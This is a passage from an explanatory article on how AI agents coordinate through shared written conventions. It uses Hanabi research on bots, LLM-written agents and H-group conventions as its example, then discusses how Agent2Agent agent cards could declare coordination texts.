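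A turn adds 0.2 × 0.69, or about 0.14, to the loss if the network gives the program's action a probability of 0.5, and about 0.92 if the probability is 0.01. Self-play alone doesn't favour either of two equally good conventions, so a modest penalty can decide which one the network learns. The network can still depart from the program where another move raises the score enough to outweigh the penalty.

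The resulting networks averaged about 24 points with one another and about 22 with Will-Hanabi, more than the bot achieves with a copy of itself. They seem to have kept the bot's conventions while playing better within them. But this method requires a simulator, extensive practice and a program that already interprets the text correctly, and two assistants arranging a single meeting would have none of these.

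### Partners modelled on human play

Tests with people are slow and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević and colleagues built bots from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on hanab.live, in which all the players followed H-group conventions. The researchers first trained networks to imitate the players' moves. These networks did badly in situations the records didn't cover, and the two-player ones lost all their lives in 11 to 18 percent of games with copies of themselves. Further training in self-play, with a penalty for departing from the imitation, reduced this to 0.1 percent or less. In games they had not trained on, the finished two-player bots preferred the same move as the human player 63 percent of the time. The researchers keep the bots on their own server and limit each entrant to 1,000 games to stop developers from tailoring agents to the bots.

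Off-Belief Learning, which uses no human games, was the best two-player entry in the first results, scoring 21.04, though Chirra and colleagues later measured 19.70. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model that chose each move directly, scored 5.43 without the H-group text and 9.91 with it. Its median score was zero both times, so it lost all its lives in at least half of its games.

The H-group text helped Chirra's coding agents much less with these bots than with Will-Hanabi. GPT-6 Astra's score rose slightly and Claude Fable 5.1's fell slightly, and both changes could be due to chance. One likely reason is that the text covered only Level 1, the beginner rules. Dizdarević and colleagues describe the H-group conventions as a collection of techniques that players mix and adapt during a game, depending on their strength. An agent that knows only the beginner rules may misread a more advanced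 partner.

Off-Belief Learning scored almost four times as much when paired with the bots modelled on people as with Will-Hanabi, although both kinds of partner use H-group conventions. The bots modelled on people were trained on human games in many styles, and they take the whole history of a game into account, including a partner's unexpected moves. This may make them more forgiving than a bot that applies written rules. Dizdarević and colleagues have not yet tested whether results with their bots carry over to real people.

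### Who writes the text and who follows it

The H-Group developed its conventions through play, agreeing on them at the start of each game and beginning to document them as the list grew. A newcomer who reads the text gets the results of that shared history without having taken part in it. The group also invites other players to adopt individual strategies, which spreads the conventions but creates partners who know only some of them.

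In Hanabi, nobody loses by adopting another player's convention, because the whole team gets the same score. Developers of scheduling assistants or driverless cars have less reason to agree. Each may want a text whose fallback norm favours its own customers, or may have a different idea of fairness. Hayler and colleagues assume that developers can agree on a definition, which is more plausible for a rule like "avoid arbitrary codes" than for "the northbound car goes first".

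Even a good set of written conventions helps only if each agent can expect its partner to use it. Human Hanabi players announce their conventions for this reason. H-Group's *learning path* sorts its conventions into levels, and newer players are supposed to say before a game which level they want. Board Game Arena, a gaming website with its own Hanabi conventions, lets whoever opens a table display which conventions apply at that table.

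Similar conventions can still clash. In the forum thread *can there be a way for beginners to learn how to play*, a player warns that the two communities' conventions overlap a lot but differ on colour hints that include the chop. Suppose a hint points out two red cards, the chop and a newer one. An H-Group player takes the chop as the focus, while a partner from the other website may focus on the newer card and play the wrong one.

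An agent can also check a partner's declared convention against its behaviour. Suppose an agent is 90 percent sure its partner follows the Good Touch Principle. A partner that follows it points out a useless card in 2 percent of hints, compared with 30 percent for a partner that doesn't. After one such hint, the probability that the partner follows the principle falls to 0.018/(0.018 + 0.030), or about 38 percent. One of Claude Fable 5.1's Hanabi programs has a simpler safeguard. If it misreads a hint as meaning a card is playable and loses a life by playing it, it gives less weight to what it infers from hints. After a second such mistake, it relies only on what hints literally reveal.

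Two agents with the same text may still interpret it differently. Chirra's coding agents were told to expect differences in tactics, attitudes to risk and tie-breaking wherever the conventions left room. These differences were small for the strongest models. Programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote separately scored 21.11 with each other and 21.53 with their own copies. The gap was larger for GPT-5.5, whose programs scored 7.42 and 11.40. Worked examples could be used to test, before a first meeting, whether an agent can apply a rule rather than only recite it.

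A text can also include ways to repair mistakes. The H-Group, for example, has a "fix clue" for when a hint violates the Good Touch Principle, such as by marking a duplicate card. But in *the depth of hanabi* (Chen, 2023), a player describes harder variants of the game in which rigidly following existing conventions no longer works. An agent that sees its partner break a rule therefore has to consider that the partner may have had a good reason.

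### What Agent2Agent lets an agent declare

Agent2Agent is an open standard for communication between agents from different developers. Its main goals, according to the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, are for agents to discover each other's capabilities, agree on formats such as text or files, and work on tasks together without access to each other's inner workings.

Each agent publishes an "agent card", a file that other programs can read. According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, the card describes the agent's identity, capabilities and skills. The capabilities are technical, such as whether the agent can send its answer piece by piece or report progress on a long task. For each skill, the card lists a name, a description, tags, example prompts, and the types of input and output. For example, a scheduling assistant could declare that it books meetings and accepts requests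 in plain text.

To choose a technical format under the standard, the other side reads the agent's card, which lists its interfaces in order of preference, and uses the first one it supports, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. If it supports none, the connection fails. A request that doesn't state its version is treated as version 0.3, even though 1.0 is available. This works like a fallback norm because the two sides have different roles and one side's order of preference decides.

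None of these fields records what an agent wants, which conventions it follows or how it settles disagreements. A developer could put this information in the free-text description, but a partner might overlook or misread it. Cards can also list extensions to the standard, so developers could agree on an extension that names a coordination text and its version, and use the same procedure to choose one that both agents support. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* advises developers to treat a card as a contract and to give it a new version number when they change a skill's identifier or the capabilities. The same practice would matter for a coordination text, because changing one word could reverse a signal's meaning.

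If both cards listed the same fallback norm, each scheduling assistant could trust the other's stated favourite day, but not its claim about how much that day matters. Version 1.0 added signed cards, which *A2A Protocol* describes as a way to verify an agent's identity. A signature can confirm who issued a declaration, but the other agent still has to judge from the issuer's behaviour whether the declaration is true.
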